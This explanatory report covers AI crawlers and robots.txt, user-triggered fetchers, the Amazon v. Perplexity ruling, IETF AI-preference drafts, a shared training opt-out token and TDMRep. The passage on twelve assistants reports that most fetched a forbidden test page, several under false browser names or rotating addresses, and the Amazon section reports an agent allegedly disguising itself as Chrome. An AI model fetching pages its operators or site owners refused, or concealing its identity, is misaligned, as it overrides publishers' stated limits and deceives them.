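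Common Crawl's free archive is the most important of these indirect routes. FineWeb, a widely used training dataset built from it, contained 197,151 pages from 75 of the 108 domains that Cui and colleagues found had written policies forbidding AI training. Common Crawl's bot may have collected these pages without breaking any robots.txt rule, because many sites forbid training in their policies but don't name every relevant bot in the file. Cui and colleagues also found 5,880 cases in which a site's rules for an AI company's own bot conflicted with its rules for Common Crawl's. A site that refuses GPTBot but admits Common Crawl's bot can still end up in OpenAI's training data, even if its server logs show no violations.

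An AI company can keep its promise that its own crawlers will obey robots.txt and still train on pages whose publishers refused them, by buying data from third-party scrapers or using sources such as Common Crawl. In November 2026 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI backed a new training opt-out that sites would write in robots.txt. Paul Bannister, chief strategy officer of the media company Raptive, told reporters that the four companies had not promised to stop doing either.

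## Pages fetched by AI assistants on a user's behalf

When someone asks ChatGPT who nearby can collect a swarm of bees, it may answer from an index that OpenAI built earlier, or it may load a local beekeepers' page on the spot. AI companies disagree about whether robots.txt applies to pages fetched in response to a user's question, and a US appeals court has ruled on a closely related dispute.

### From a question to a page

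When the model determines that it needs a page, it takes the address from the user's message or picks one from search results. A program on OpenAI's servers then requests the page under the name ChatGPT-User and passes the text to the model, which uses it to write the answer. This is called grounding, so the visit itself doesn't change the model's parameters.

Training crawlers collect pages without a user's question to prompt them. GPTBot, for example, fetches pages on OpenAI's schedule, and their text may enter a training set months later. OpenAI states in its crawler documentation that ChatGPT-User, by contrast, doesn't crawl the web automatically.

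A browser agent works inside the user's browser. The best-known example is the Assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser. When it shops, according to a court opinion quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th circuit reverses injunction* (2026), the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser window and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site. The user's computer makes the page requests, so the agent can also open pages that require the user's login.

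| | Training crawler | User-triggered fetcher | Browser agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts the visit | The company's schedule | A user's question | A user's instruction |
| Where the request comes from | The company's servers | The company's servers | The user's computer |
| Name the site should see | The crawler's, such as GPTBot | The fetcher's, such as ChatGPT-User | Often just the browser's |
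| Access to the user's accounts | No | Normally no | Yes, if the user is logged in |

Traffic from agents that click links and fill in forms grew by 7,851% in a year, according to figures from the security company HUMAN that Fortune (2026) reported. But it started from a very low level, and *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* (2026), which summarises the same research, notes that agents still produced a tiny percentage of AI-driven traffic in 2025.

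### What the operators promise

Until 9 December 2025, OpenAI's documentation applied robots.txt to ChatGPT-User as well as to its two crawlers. OpenAI then removed ChatGPT-User from the relevant sentence, and PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes* concluded that ChatGPT-User would now ignore the file. OpenAI says only that "robots.txt rules may not apply" because users initiate these visits, so a site owner can't tell from this which visits will follow the rules.

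Perplexity says its fetcher, Perplexity-User, generally ignores robots.txt for the same reason. Google took this position for Google-Agent on 20 March 2026, when it added the program to its list of user-triggered fetchers. Anthropic, by contrast, clarified on 25 February 2026 that all three of its bots respect robots.txt, including Claude-User, which loads pages for people using Claude. PPC Land (2026) reports both dates.

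Anthropic's policy shows that a company can sell an assistant and still apply robots.txt to the pages its users ask about. This can inconvenience those users. If the beekeepers disallowed Claude-User, Claude would have to tell the neighbour that it couldn't open the page, even though the neighbour could open it with one click.

Disallowing every OpenAI program can also backfire. OAI-SearchBot determines whether a site appears in ChatGPT's search answers, and OpenAI treats a rule against it as binding. Southern notes that a site that disallows both OAI-SearchBot and ChatGPT-User loses that visibility, and ChatGPT-User may visit anyway. If the beekeepers object only to training, they need to disallow only GPTBot.

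### TollBit's figures for early 2026

The main source of numbers on these fetchers is TollBit's *State of the Bots* (2026), whose first-half edition is titled "The Bad Bots". TollBit's paywall and its marketplace, where AI companies can license publishers' content, both give it a commercial interest in robots.txt failing.

The most widely quoted figure from TollBit's report, as Southern describes it, is that about 15% of the AI page fetchers TollBit identified reached addresses that the European sites in the report had disallowed. This is a share of identified fetchers, not of requests or websites. Three fetchers out of 20 would make up 15% whether they sent most of the traffic or hardly any. The calculation would also leave out any fetcher that TollBit mistook for an ordinary browser.

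A few programs made most of the requests for disallowed pages. Southern reports that ChatGPT-User, Bytespider and Youbot loaded such pages on nearly half of the European sites whose robots.txt files named them. TollBit counts every request for a disallowed page as a bypass, regardless of what the operator has promised, so its count for ChatGPT-User records visits that OpenAI had warned site owners to expect.

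Fewer sites disallow newer fetchers. Only 9% of European sites disallow Claude-User and 13% disallow Perplexity-User, compared with 26% for each in North America. Even if Claude-User ignored every rule, it could fetch disallowed pages on at most about 9% of European sites. PPC Land rightly warns that a low count of bypasses may show only that few site operators have heard of the fetcher.

TollBit's "nearly half" avoids that problem by counting only sites that name the fetcher, but it still depends on how active the fetcher is. TollBit's previous report found ChatGPT-User about 16 times as active as Perplexity's agent, according to a summary in TechRadar's *AI bot web traffic is closing in on human usage, experts warn*. Even if both ignored robots.txt completely, their figures could differ widely. If Perplexity's agent had a 4% chance of reaching a closed page on any given site, ChatGPT-User,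 with 16 times as many independent chances, would reach closed pages on about 48% of sites (1 − 0.96¹⁶).

The previous report also found that bots ignored robots.txt about 30% of the time on average, and that ChatGPT-User ignored it up to 42% of the time. These figures measure how often bots broke the rules, while the 15% is the share of fetchers that broke them at all, so comparing them doesn't show that compliance improved in 2026.

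TollBit also found that bots ignored the rules of the median European site nearly three times as often as those of the median North American site, Digiday reports. TollBit's cofounder Olivia Joslin suggested that AI companies may be looking for text in Europe's many languages. Part of the difference could also come from which bots the sites name in robots.txt. European sites have written few rules for the newer fetchers, so a larger share of their rules probably concerns ChatGPT-User, the fetcher that reached disallowed pages on the most sites.

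### Twelve assistants and a forbidden page

Averages like these can't show what a particular assistant does when a user asks it to open a page that robots.txt disallows. Search Engine World's *Do AI Assistants Actually Respect Your robots.txt?* describes a direct test. The testers gave each of twelve assistants its own two pages on a small live website, one allowed and one disallowed. Each page had an unguessable address, no links pointing to it and a secret reference number in its text. The testers pasted each address into the assistant's chat by hand, asked for a summary and the number, and recorded every request that reached the server.

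This design rules out several explanations that complicate other studies. No crawler could have found the pages earlier, so an assistant couldn't answer from a stored copy. Each address went to only one assistant, so the testers could tell which assistant a request came from even when the program used a false name. An assistant that reported the right number must have obtained the page's text, since it couldn't have guessed it. The open page served as a control, because an assistant that loaded it was able to read the site.

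| Assistant | How its fetcher identified itself | Loaded the forbidden page? |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity | By its documented name | No |
| Mistral | By its own name | Yes |
| Gemini | As "Google", with no mention of Gemini | Yes |
| Meta AI | As a different Meta bot from the documented fetcher | Yes |
| Microsoft Copilot | As Chrome on Linux, through the scraping company Diffbot | Yes |
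| DeepSeek, Qwen, Grok, Kimi | As ordinary browsers | Yes |
| ERNIE | Under several false names, one of them just "pc" | Yes |

Only three of the twelve assistants did not fetch the forbidden page. Most of the others also used names that a site owner wouldn't have known to disallow. Grok's requests for a single prompt came from 17 network addresses in countries including France, Mexico and Brazil. Kimi's came from ten addresses, and some of its requests listed a nonexistent version of Windows.

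Search Engine World ran one round on one site, so an assistant that obeys half the time had an even chance of passing. The article also contradicts itself, saying that the assistants reported the exact secret number from every page they fetched, but also that Perplexity denied having access to a page its fetcher had just loaded. This doesn't affect the verdicts, which are based on the server log.

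The good results for ChatGPT and Perplexity are surprising because both companies reserve the right to ignore robots.txt for such visits. A pasted link is also the clearest case of a user choosing a page, so an assistant that claims to act as the user's browser had good reason to open it. ChatGPT may treat pasted links differently from pages it finds by searching, or OpenAI may have changed its fetcher between TollBit's measurements and the test. Site owners are safer relying on the documentation than on the test results, because either company could start ignoring robots.txt without notice.

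### A browser or a service

Perplexity's defence against Cloudflare amounts to treating the assistant as the user's browser. Browsers such as Firefox aren't expected to read robots.txt before following a link, and the standard addresses crawlers. People already use software that changes how they receive a page, such as screen readers and translation tools, without asking the site's permission. If robots.txt applied to all such software, site owners could decide which tools their readers may use. A blind person who relies on an assistant would then lose access to any page that blocked it, while others could still read the page.

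Publishers can answer that an AI assistant, unlike a browser, chooses which pages to read. A user who asks about bee swarms hasn't requested any particular beekeeper's page. The assistant picks the sources and extracts what it needs for an answer. That answer may make a visit to the site unnecessary, so the AI company keeps the customer even though the site paid to serve the page.

TollBit's European data, as reported by Digiday, give this complaint some support. AI bots made 227 scrapes for every visitor that AI apps sent back in the second quarter of 2026, up from 150 in the first. But that ratio covers AI scraping in general, not just user-triggered fetches. The same data include only about one AI scrape for every 33 human visits, which suggests that lost readers are a bigger worry than server load.

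The comparison between an AI assistant and a browser is convincing when a user pastes a link and the assistant reads the page once for that user. It is weaker when the company's software picks the page, and weaker still if the company keeps the text to answer other people's questions. The company is then building a collection, even though a user's question prompted the first visit. Robots.txt can't separate these cases because the fetcher uses the same name in all of them. Proposed standards are meant to regulate what companies do with the text instead.

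### Amazon v. Perplexity

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 over the shopping agent in Perplexity's Comet browser. It sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a 1986 federal law against unauthorised access to computers, and a similar Californian law. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the main allegation was that the agent entered customers' password-protected accounts at their direction without identifying itself. Amazon also alleged that Comet sent the same user agent string as Google Chrome, and that Perplexity continued after Amazon had tried to block the agent and sent a cease-and-desist letter.

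On 9 March 2026, a district court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary ban while the case continued. The court reasoned that Perplexity needed Amazon's authorisation even if the customers had given permission. The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit soon put the ban on hold.

The appeal depended on who was visiting Amazon. Perplexity argued that its users were the visitors. Amazon called those users intermediaries between Perplexity and Amazon's store, according to MediaPost's *Perplexity Presses Appeals Court To Scrap Amazon Ban*. At the hearing, Judge Eric Tung suggested a different analogy, in which the user hands Perplexity a key and Perplexity goes in. Stockopedia quotes Tung as saying that much of the case "turns on the proper analogy".

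The appeals court lifted the injunction on 4 August. McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026) explains that the judges regarded the Assistant as "a tool, not a person" and the user as the one who accessed Amazon's computers. They also worried that Amazon's theory could make ordinary users criminally liable for using an agent. The technical design supported their conclusion, because Perplexity's servers never connected directly to Amazon's. PPC Land's *Why Amazon's $69 billion ad business hangs on a browser lawsuit* reports that Amazon's own expert had conceded this.

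The ruling supports the browser argument, but the judges limited it to "access" under the CFAA and to the evidence before them. OpenAI's own servers request the page for ChatGPT-User, so the company couldn't rely on the same fact. It might not need to when the page is public. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) cites *hiQ v. LinkedIn*, an earlier case in which the Ninth Circuit held that scraping public data isn't access without authorisation. The beekeepers would therefore be unlikely to succeed under the CFAA against either kind of program.

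The opposing view, that the AI company is the one acting, may still succeed under other laws. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law and added comments to McCarthy's article, compares the case with *Ticketmaster v. RMG* from 2007. RMG supplied ticket brokers with buying software and, as Goldman understands the unclear facts, relayed their requests through many network addresses to avoid blocks. Ticketmaster won on several legal theories. Goldman expects courts to examine how much an AI company helps its users' agents, and to hold the company responsible if its help exceeds some limit that nobody has yet defined.

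The judges also noted that Amazon can still regulate its own users through terms of service. Goldman warns that this could expose people to legal claims for sending an agent to a site without checking its terms. But Goldman also asks why the law shouldn't support a refusal as clear as Amazon's.

Amazon asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 18 August. On 10 September, the court rejected Amazon's latest attempt to stop Perplexity and left the August ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then filed an amended complaint on 21 September. The complaint relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that evidence from Perplexity's own servers contradicted, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). New evidence about how Comet works could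 matter a great deal, since the August ruling covered only the evidence the judges had.

The evening before that filing, Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Amazon says Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details, but Meta says Muse can't see their passwords. People who send Muse to the store now see a pop-up saying that an unauthorised agent violates Amazon's conditions of use, "to which our customers have agreed". The beekeepers would find that argument harder to make, because anyone can read their advice on swarms without opening an account or accepting terms.

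## The proposed IETF vocabulary and the shared training opt-out

Robots.txt rules govern which pages a crawler fetches, but publishers' complaints about AI mostly concern what companies do with the text afterwards. Since early 2025 an IETF working group called AI Preferences, or AIPREF, has been drafting a standard way to state preferences about use, but it has not finished. On 30 October 2026 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI backed a shortcut written by an Anthropic engineer, a single robots.txt entry that lets a publisher refuse AI training at every participating company.

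### Two kinds of use and three possible answers

Under its charter, reproduced in the IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref) Internet Drafts*, the group is to produce a vocabulary, a way to attach it to content, and a method for reconciling several preferences about the same content. Keller and Thomson are writing the vocabulary and the method. Earlier versions of their draft had a category for AI use in general, but the 19 August 2026 version has only two, AI model training and search.

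In the draft, AI model training means using content to modify the learned parameters of a model that generates synthetic content. The definition covers the original training run and later adjustments to a finished model. It excludes models that only classify or rank, so training a spam filter on the beekeepers' pages would not count.

The proposed vocabulary defines search as an application whose main purpose is to select pages and send users to them. Results must link to the place the page came from, and excerpts must help users judge whether the page is relevant. Summaries don't count as search. A site that allows search also allows the search engine's internal processing, including training models, provided the models and their output are used only for the search engine. A site that refuses AI training but allows search therefore still permits some training.

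In the draft's sample format, a site that refuses AI training but allows search writes `train-ai=n, search=y`. Software that reads the statement marks each category as allowed, disallowed or unknown. A category the site doesn't mention is unknown, and the draft lets the recipient choose a default. If an AI assistant summarises the beekeepers' advice on swarms for a neighbour, that is neither training nor search, so the beekeepers have no label for allowing or refusing it.

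The wording may already be out of date. Writing in November, Alissa Cooper, who directs the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre, reports in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (2026) that the group updated both definitions after meeting in person at the end of August. She says the group has mostly reached provisional agreement on search but is still discussing some of the wording on training. The August draft carries a warning that its contents do not reflect consensus.

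### Attaching a preference to a page

The second draft, *Associating AI Usage Preferences with Content in HTTP* (Illyes and Thomson, 2026), gives a site two ways to deliver such a statement. The server can send it in a header, a line of information that accompanies the page but isn't shown to visitors, or the site can add it to robots.txt using a new kind of rule called Content-Usage.

One advantage of the header is that it reaches AI assistants' user-triggered fetchers even when they never request robots.txt, because it arrives with the page. A fetcher would still disregard the preference if its makers programmed it to ignore the header or didn't program it to check for one.

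In robots.txt, Content-Usage rules stand beside the familiar ones. The beekeepers' nephew might write:

```
User-Agent: *
Disallow: /swarms/rota/
Content-Usage: train-ai=n
Content-Usage: /swarms/ train-ai=y
```

A crawler first uses the "disallow" rule to decide whether it may fetch a page, then uses the Content-Usage rules to find out what its operator may do with the text. In both steps, the rule with the longest matching path applies.

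| Page | May the crawler fetch it? | Training preference |
|---|---|---|
| /honey-show/ | Yes | Disallowed |
| /swarms/advice | Yes | Allowed, because "/swarms/" is the more specific path |
| /swarms/rota/ | No | None |

The rota in the last row has no usage preference under the draft, because the nephew has closed it to crawlers and Illyes and Thomson attach preferences only to pages that crawlers may fetch. Someone who obtains the rota in another way can't learn from the file that the nephew objects to training.

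Like an ordinary robots.txt rule, a new preference doesn't apply to copies a crawler already holds. It takes effect only after the crawler fetches the updated file and then fetches the page again.

### When statements conflict or contain a mistake

Suppose the beekeepers' hosting company adds the header `train-ai=n` to every page it serves, while the nephew's robots.txt states `train-ai=y, search=y` for the swarm advice. A crawler that fetches the advice now has two statements, which Keller and Thomson's method combines separately for each category. A use is disallowed if any statement disallows it, allowed if at least one allows it and none disallows it, and unknown otherwise.

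| | Header | robots.txt | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Disallowed | Allowed | Disallowed |
| Search | Not mentioned | Allowed | Allowed |

The host's default overrides the nephew's deliberate permission, and he may never find out. The same rule protects a photographer who refuses training on a platform that generally permits it. This is the opposite of the robots.txt convention, where "allow" wins when equivalent crawling rules conflict. An agreement between the parties can still override the result, so a newspaper that has licensed its articles to an AI company can refuse training to everyone else without cancelling the licence.

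When there is more than one statement, the most restrictive one wins, so two separate Content-Usage lines for the same path, one with `train-ai=y` and the other with `train-ai=n`, mean no. If a single statement repeats a label, the last value counts, so `train-ai=n, train-ai=y` means yes.

Small slips can also erase a preference. Here is how software following the August draft would read five attempts to refuse training and allow search:

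| What the nephew writes | Training | Search |
|---|---|---|
| `train-ai=n, search=y` | Disallowed | Allowed |
| `train-ai=no, search=y` | Unknown | Allowed |
| `train-ai="n", search=y` | Unknown | Allowed |
| `train-ai=n, train-ai, search=y` | Unknown | Allowed |
| `train-ai=n, Search=y` | Unknown | Unknown |

In the second row, "no" is not one of the two permitted values. In the third, the quotation marks change the value's data type. In the fourth, the label is repeated without a value, and because the last occurrence counts, it cancels the earlier refusal. In the fifth, the capital S makes the whole line unreadable, so a typo in the search preference also removes the training preference.

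The draft does not treat most of these slips as errors, and a crawler has no way to warn the site. A slip can erase a permission as easily as a refusal, but a company that trains on everything nobody has refused will treat "unknown" as permission, so mistakes do more harm to people who refuse than to those who don't mind.

### Why the group could not agree

The vocabulary grew out of a proposal by Open Future, the policy organisation where Keller works. An early copy on the IETF group's page had five categories: text and data mining (automated analysis), AI training, generative AI training, search, and AI inference (running a finished model). Another copy from the group has "AI use" instead of inference. The first three categories were nested, since generative AI training is a kind of AI training, which is a kind of text and data mining. The August 2026 draft keeps only generative AI training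 and search.

Open Future's *IEFT AI preferences working group* (2025) describes a design meeting on 17 and 18 July 2025 that was meant to prepare both drafts for a final call for consensus on the mailing list. The chairs saw a reasonable level of agreement, though two vocabulary issues were still open. The last call then failed to produce consensus, and the group missed its milestones.

A broad category such as text and data mining covers training, but it also covers a search engine's index, a researcher counting words and a program checking for broken links. Few sites want to refuse all of these uses. Narrow categories avoid this problem but leave some uses uncovered. For example, a publisher could have used the old text and data mining category to refuse to let a hedge fund analyse its articles to predict share prices, but the vocabulary no longer has a category for that use.

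Search was harder to define than training, and according to Cooper the discussions were more heated. Search engines have used machine learning for years to rank pages, and their results pages now often mix links with AI-written answers. A definition based on technology would have grouped the ranked links with the AI-written answers. Keller and Thomson instead try to describe observable outcomes, which works fairly well for search because anyone can check whether a result links to its source. It works badly for training because an outsider can't observe whether a page altered a model's parameters.

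The remaining dispute is over the use of a page by a model to produce an answer. Cooper describes contentious and continuing talks about a category that has been variously called "AI use", "inference" and "grounding". One difficulty is that very different activities look technically alike. An answer engine that summarises thousands of sites for the public and a program that simplifies one page for a reader with dyslexia both give a model some text and return what it writes. Publishers mainly want to refuse the first, but a category broad enough to cover it can easily cover the second. The search definition addresses a small part of this problem by permitting translation, transcription and text-to-speech of titles and excerpts.

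Some participants preferred different distinctions. *A Vocabulary for Controlling Usage of Content* (Madhavan, Canel and colleagues, 2026), a separate draft by Microsoft employees, proposes its own terms for content that search and AI crawlers collect. Krishna Madhavan, its first author, later announced Microsoft's own settings for grounding before the group had settled the question.

### A name that belongs to no crawler

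Kevin Kelley, a technical lead for standards at Anthropic, avoided the dispute by leaving everything except training out. Kelley, in *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, submitted on 30 October 2026, proposes a policy token that works like Google-Extended but addresses every AI company. The example in the draft, which Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*, reproduces, has three lines:

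```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press-kit/
```

The draft uses the AIPREF vocabulary's definition of AI training. To find the preference for a page, a company compares the page's path with both rules, as a crawler would. A news article at /news/today matches only "/", so the site's owner objects to training on it. A logo at /press-kit/logo matches both rules, and the longer one takes precedence, so the owner is in favour of training on the logo. "Allow" here means that the owner wants the training, rather than merely not objecting to it.

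Neither rule affects crawling. Sasson (2026) points out in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out* that a training crawler can respect the entry and still request every page on the site. An operator worried about server load, or who doesn't want the text copied at all, needs the ordinary rules for named crawlers or a block at the server.

Kessler (2026), in *One robots.txt line, four AI companies*, reports that the draft forbids companies from treating a wildcard group as applying to the token. The restriction makes sense because site owners wrote their wildcard groups to control crawling, many of them before language models existed. If those groups applied to the token, an old file with `User-Agent: *` and `Allow: /` would become a statement in favour of AI training, and a rule keeping crawlers away from a slow archive would become an objection to training on it.

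The restriction also means that a site can block every bot without stating a preference about training. Reuters and Dow Jones use a wildcard group in robots.txt to refuse unlisted bots. Crawlers that obey the group won't collect their articles, but a company could still get the same text elsewhere, and the publishers' robots.txt files contain no preference about training on it unless the publishers add the token.

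If a robots.txt file has no group for the token, the site has expressed no preference. Kelley told the working group's mailing list that this was true of every such file published up to then. A rule against GPTBot still holds OpenAI to whatever it has promised about GPTBot, but it isn't a general refusal that applies to Google or Microsoft.

### What each company has promised

All four companies gave roughly the same reason for supporting the token: site owners should not have to write separate rules for each AI developer. But their promises differ more than the shared announcement suggests.

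| Company | When it will honour the token | What the token will affect |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No date; work has begun | Training |
| Google | Early 2027 | Gemini training, and grounding in Gemini Apps and Vertex AI unless the site has a rule for Google-Extended |
| Microsoft | 1 February 2027 | Training; grounding has its own setting |
| OpenAI | "In the coming months" | "Foundational generative AI training" |

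Reports disagree about whether Anthropic already honours the token. *What the new AI scraping opt-out means for your content* (Owen, 2026) relays a report in The Verge that only Anthropic does so today, while Abu-Fadel describes the company as rolling out support. In a message to the mailing list, which Rijo quotes, Kelley wrote only that Anthropic "has already started implementing support for this draft", and gave no date for it to go live. Starting to build support does not mean that Anthropic already applies the token to its training data. A site owner who objects to Anthropic training on their content should keep a rule for ClaudeBot in robots.txt for now.

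OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* describes the plan as voluntary and promises more detail once the company implements it. AIPREF's definition covers any change to a generative model's parameters, including small adjustments made after the main training run. OpenAI's post doesn't make clear whether "foundational" is a loose description of the same thing or limits the plan to the first, large-scale stage of training.

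OpenAI also says its existing crawler controls will continue to apply. Sasson notes that the company hasn't explained what happens when those controls conflict with the token. A publisher with a licensing deal might allow GPTBot by name and use the token to refuse training by everyone else. This works as intended if the rule naming GPTBot takes precedence. But if the stricter rule does, as it would under AIPREF's method for combining preferences, the site has told OpenAI not to train on articles that OpenAI has paid for, and the two companies have to rely on their contract to resolve the conflict.

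Google has answered that question for its own services. *Explaining Google-Extended* (Rijo, 2026) describes how the existing token Google-Extended controls both the training of Gemini models and grounding in the Gemini app and in Vertex AI, Google's service for developers. If a site refuses training through the shared token and has no rule for Google-Extended, Google will treat it as having refused Google-Extended too. This also removes the site from Gemini's grounded answers, even though it expressed a preference only about training.

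Gemini would then no longer use the beekeepers' page to answer a neighbour's question about a swarm in the chimney. The page would stay in ordinary Google Search. It could also appear in AI Overviews and AI Mode, the AI-written answers in Google's search results, because Google controls those through its search crawler's rules and a separate setting for site owners.

The nephew could add a group that explicitly allows Google-Extended. Google would treat that group as the more specific instruction, which would bring the page back into Gemini's answers. But Google-Extended also covers training, so the extra group would apparently permit the training that the shared token was meant to refuse. Sasson found no way in Google's documentation to refuse Gemini training and keep Gemini grounding. Kessler warns that the number of pages Gemini can cite could fall in 2027, even though the publishers meant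 only to refuse training.

Meta has not committed to the token. Abu-Fadel reports that Andy Stone, a Meta spokesperson, strongly backed letting publishers state their wishes about the use of their work in a post on X. That position is compatible with honouring the token, ignoring it, or offering something else. Until Meta decides, publishers still need a separate rule for Meta's crawlers in the same file as the token, which was supposed to replace a list of crawlers.

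### Microsoft's separate choice about grounding

Microsoft went further than the other three by separating training and grounding, two uses that Google bundles together. It will read the shared token for training, and it is introducing a page-level preference for grounding that site owners set in a tag in the page's code or in a header.

The grounding preference has three values. The default allows grounding. A full refusal keeps the page out of AI answers that Microsoft's systems help generate. The third value, DisallowExtended, lets Microsoft's own products such as Copilot use the page but withholds it from Web IQ, the grounding service that Microsoft sells to other businesses. None of the three values affects whether the page appears in Bing's ordinary search results, though Microsoft warns that restricting grounding can make a site less visible in AI products.

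The beekeepers could therefore refuse training and still let Copilot direct neighbours to their swarm page, which is probably what they want. *Microsoft Bing Separates AI Training From AI Search Grounding With New Controls* (Schwartz, 2026) gives the same combination as an example for news publishers. DisallowExtended is useful mainly to publishers that sell access to their text, because a resold grounding service could compete with them.

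Site owners can also set the training preference for a single page, and Microsoft will follow that setting over the one in robots.txt. If robots.txt disallows training but a page's tag permits it, Microsoft may train on that page, whereas under AIPREF's method it could not. The working group's draft allows other ways of resolving conflicts, so Microsoft isn't breaking a rule. But site owners can't assume that every company will interpret the same preferences the same way.

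The change creates a trap for sites that already refused Microsoft. Since 2023 the company has accepted two older tags, NoArchive and NoCache, as AI controls, and it is now retiring them in that role. Secondary reports give two dates for this. Abu-Fadel has 1 February 2027, while Rijo, Sasson and Kessler have 1 March. The February date seems to be a mix-up, because it is the day on which Microsoft starts to honour the new preferences. The full timetable, which Sasson and Schwartz take from Microsoft's announcement, has four dates:

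| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 15 December 2026 | Sites still using the old tags can record a temporary grounding preference in Bing Webmaster Tools |
| 1 February 2027 | Microsoft begins to honour the new preferences as it crawls |
| 1 March 2027 | The old tags stop counting for training and grounding |
| 30 September 2027 | The temporary preferences expire |

Once Microsoft detects a new training or grounding preference anywhere on a site, it ignores all the old tags there. If a magazine with NoArchive on 5,000 articles tries the new grounding tag on one of them in February, the other 4,999 lose their protection at once, a month before the deadline. Adding the shared token to robots.txt seems to have the same effect, because Microsoft counts it as a training preference. The magazine should record the temporary preference first, then convert every page.

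### Objections to the shared token

Alex Springer, technical lead at SPUR, a coalition of publishers concerned with standards, objects that the draft treats training as permitted unless a publisher opts out. Strictly, Kelley's design treats a missing group as no preference, and AIPREF's vocabulary likewise records it as "unknown". Neither document contains an instruction to train on such pages. But Springer is right about the practical result, because companies that already train on any content whose publisher hasn't opted out can continue, and for them "no preference" has the same effect as permission.

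This objection has practical weight because few sites have opted out at all. In Lawenda's crawl of five national domains, about 1.3% of reachable sites had an AI opt-out of any kind. Under Kelley's draft, even those sites have expressed no shared preference until someone edits their files. The token could raise the share quickly, because a hosting company can add one entry for all its customers without having to maintain a list of crawlers. Much of the increase would then come from hosts refusing on behalf of site owners who had expressed no preference themselves.

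Springer also called the companies' joint backing of the draft, before the IETF had reviewed it, "the antithesis" of the standards process. Kelley's document is an individual draft with no formal standing, and Phillips (2026), in *One Signal, Three Decisions*, still described it that way on 28 November. Anyone can submit an individual draft, and more than a thousand people a year do. The working group has adopted its own two drafts but hasn't yet decided whether to take up Kelley's, perhaps by merging it into the attachment draft.

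Trying a design before standardising it has some merit, and the IETF has traditionally valued working software as evidence. The original robots.txt also spread by agreement among the people who ran the robots, but the companies involved here are much larger. Cooper thinks that if the largest search and AI providers read the token and site owners write it, it may become the standard in practice whatever the group decides. Publishers in the working group would then be negotiating over a design that millions of sites had already installed. The definition the token depends on is also unfinished. If the group later changes it, the companies would have to choose between following the new wording and keeping the meaning that site owners had relied on.

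Cooper's main criticism is that the companies did not offer a matching token for search, which would have let a site declare in a few lines that it welcomes search and refuses training. AIPREF's vocabulary already defines search, and Google and Microsoft, which run almost the entire web search market, both support the training token. The draft also does not cover inference, although Abu-Fadel notes that real-time retrieval has become an important part of some licensing agreements. A publisher losing readers to AI answers would gain little from a signal that covers only training.

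The best argument for the token is that crawlers can start using it soon. The attachment draft already offers a similar refusal in its Content-Usage rule, but existing software doesn't support that rule, and Google's parser, for one, drops lines it doesn't recognise. The token needs no new kind of rule, so a company that wants to honour the preference can reuse existing code for matching paths. Software that doesn't recognise the token skips its group, as it would for any unfamiliar bot, and the double underscore makes it unlikely that a parser with loose name matching will confuse the token with a real crawler.

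Deployed robots.txt software needs a small adjustment before it can read the token correctly. When it finds no group for a name, it ordinarily falls back on the wildcard group, which Kelley's draft prohibits for the token. A developer who only asked an existing parser whether `__usage_ai-training` may fetch a page would get the wrong answer on every site that has a wildcard group but no group for the token. The developer has to check first that the token's group exists. This takes a few lines of code, far less work than adding a new rule to every crawler.

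Paul Bannister of Raptive called the token "window dressing" because the four companies can still get text from third-party scrapers and Common Crawl, though he counted it as one more tool among many. Better wording can't fix this, because when a scraper copies the beekeepers' swarm advice and sells it, their preference stays on their server. Neither Kelley's token nor the Content-Usage rule requires the seller to pass the preference on.

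## Opt-outs attached to files, registries and licences

The honey show photograph has probably been shared more widely than anything else on the beekeepers' site. A member took it, the local newspaper printed it, and somebody posted it on social media. The association's robots.txt file covers only the copy on its own server, even if the nephew adds the shared training token. Several organisations have therefore designed opt-outs that stay with a photograph, or that anyone holding a copy can look up.

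### Three places to put a refusal

An opt-out tied to a location covers whatever a site publishes at that address, which can be thousands of pages, but it doesn't carry over to copies elsewhere. An opt-out inside a file stays with the file when it is copied or moved, unless software removes it. An opt-out in a registry is kept in a list by a third party, where an AI company can look up any copy it finds. The registry still works after the file has lost everything attached to it, provided that software can recognise the work and the company checks the list.

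IPTC sets technical standards for the news industry. In a position paper, it argued for putting the opt-out inside the file, because image creators want their terms to stay with a picture when someone downloads and reuses it.

### Tags and files on the publisher's server

The TDM Reservation Protocol, or TDMRep, came out of a community group at the W3C, a web standards body, and has not become a formal W3C standard. It lets a publisher make the rights reservation that EU copyright law provides for. The essential part is one line:

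```
tdm-reservation: 1
```

In the TDM Reservation Protocol (TDMRep), the line `tdm-reservation: 1` means that the owner reserves the right to text and data mining. A second line, `tdm-policy`, can link to the owner's terms. A site can send both lines as HTTP headers, put them in a page's HTML, or give the same information in a file called `tdmrep.json` in a standard folder on its server. Versions of the protocol from 2024 also let publishers embed the lines in e-books and PDFs, so that they travel with the file.

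TDMRep has no separate setting for AI training. A presentation by the group, W3C (2025), acknowledges that people see it as all or nothing, but says it "does not state NO, but RIGHTS RESERVED". A company that wants to mine the text is supposed to follow the policy link and ask. Because the policy stays on the publisher's site, the publisher can change its terms after selling an e-book. If the link stops working, the reservation remains in the book, but the terms can no longer be reached from it.

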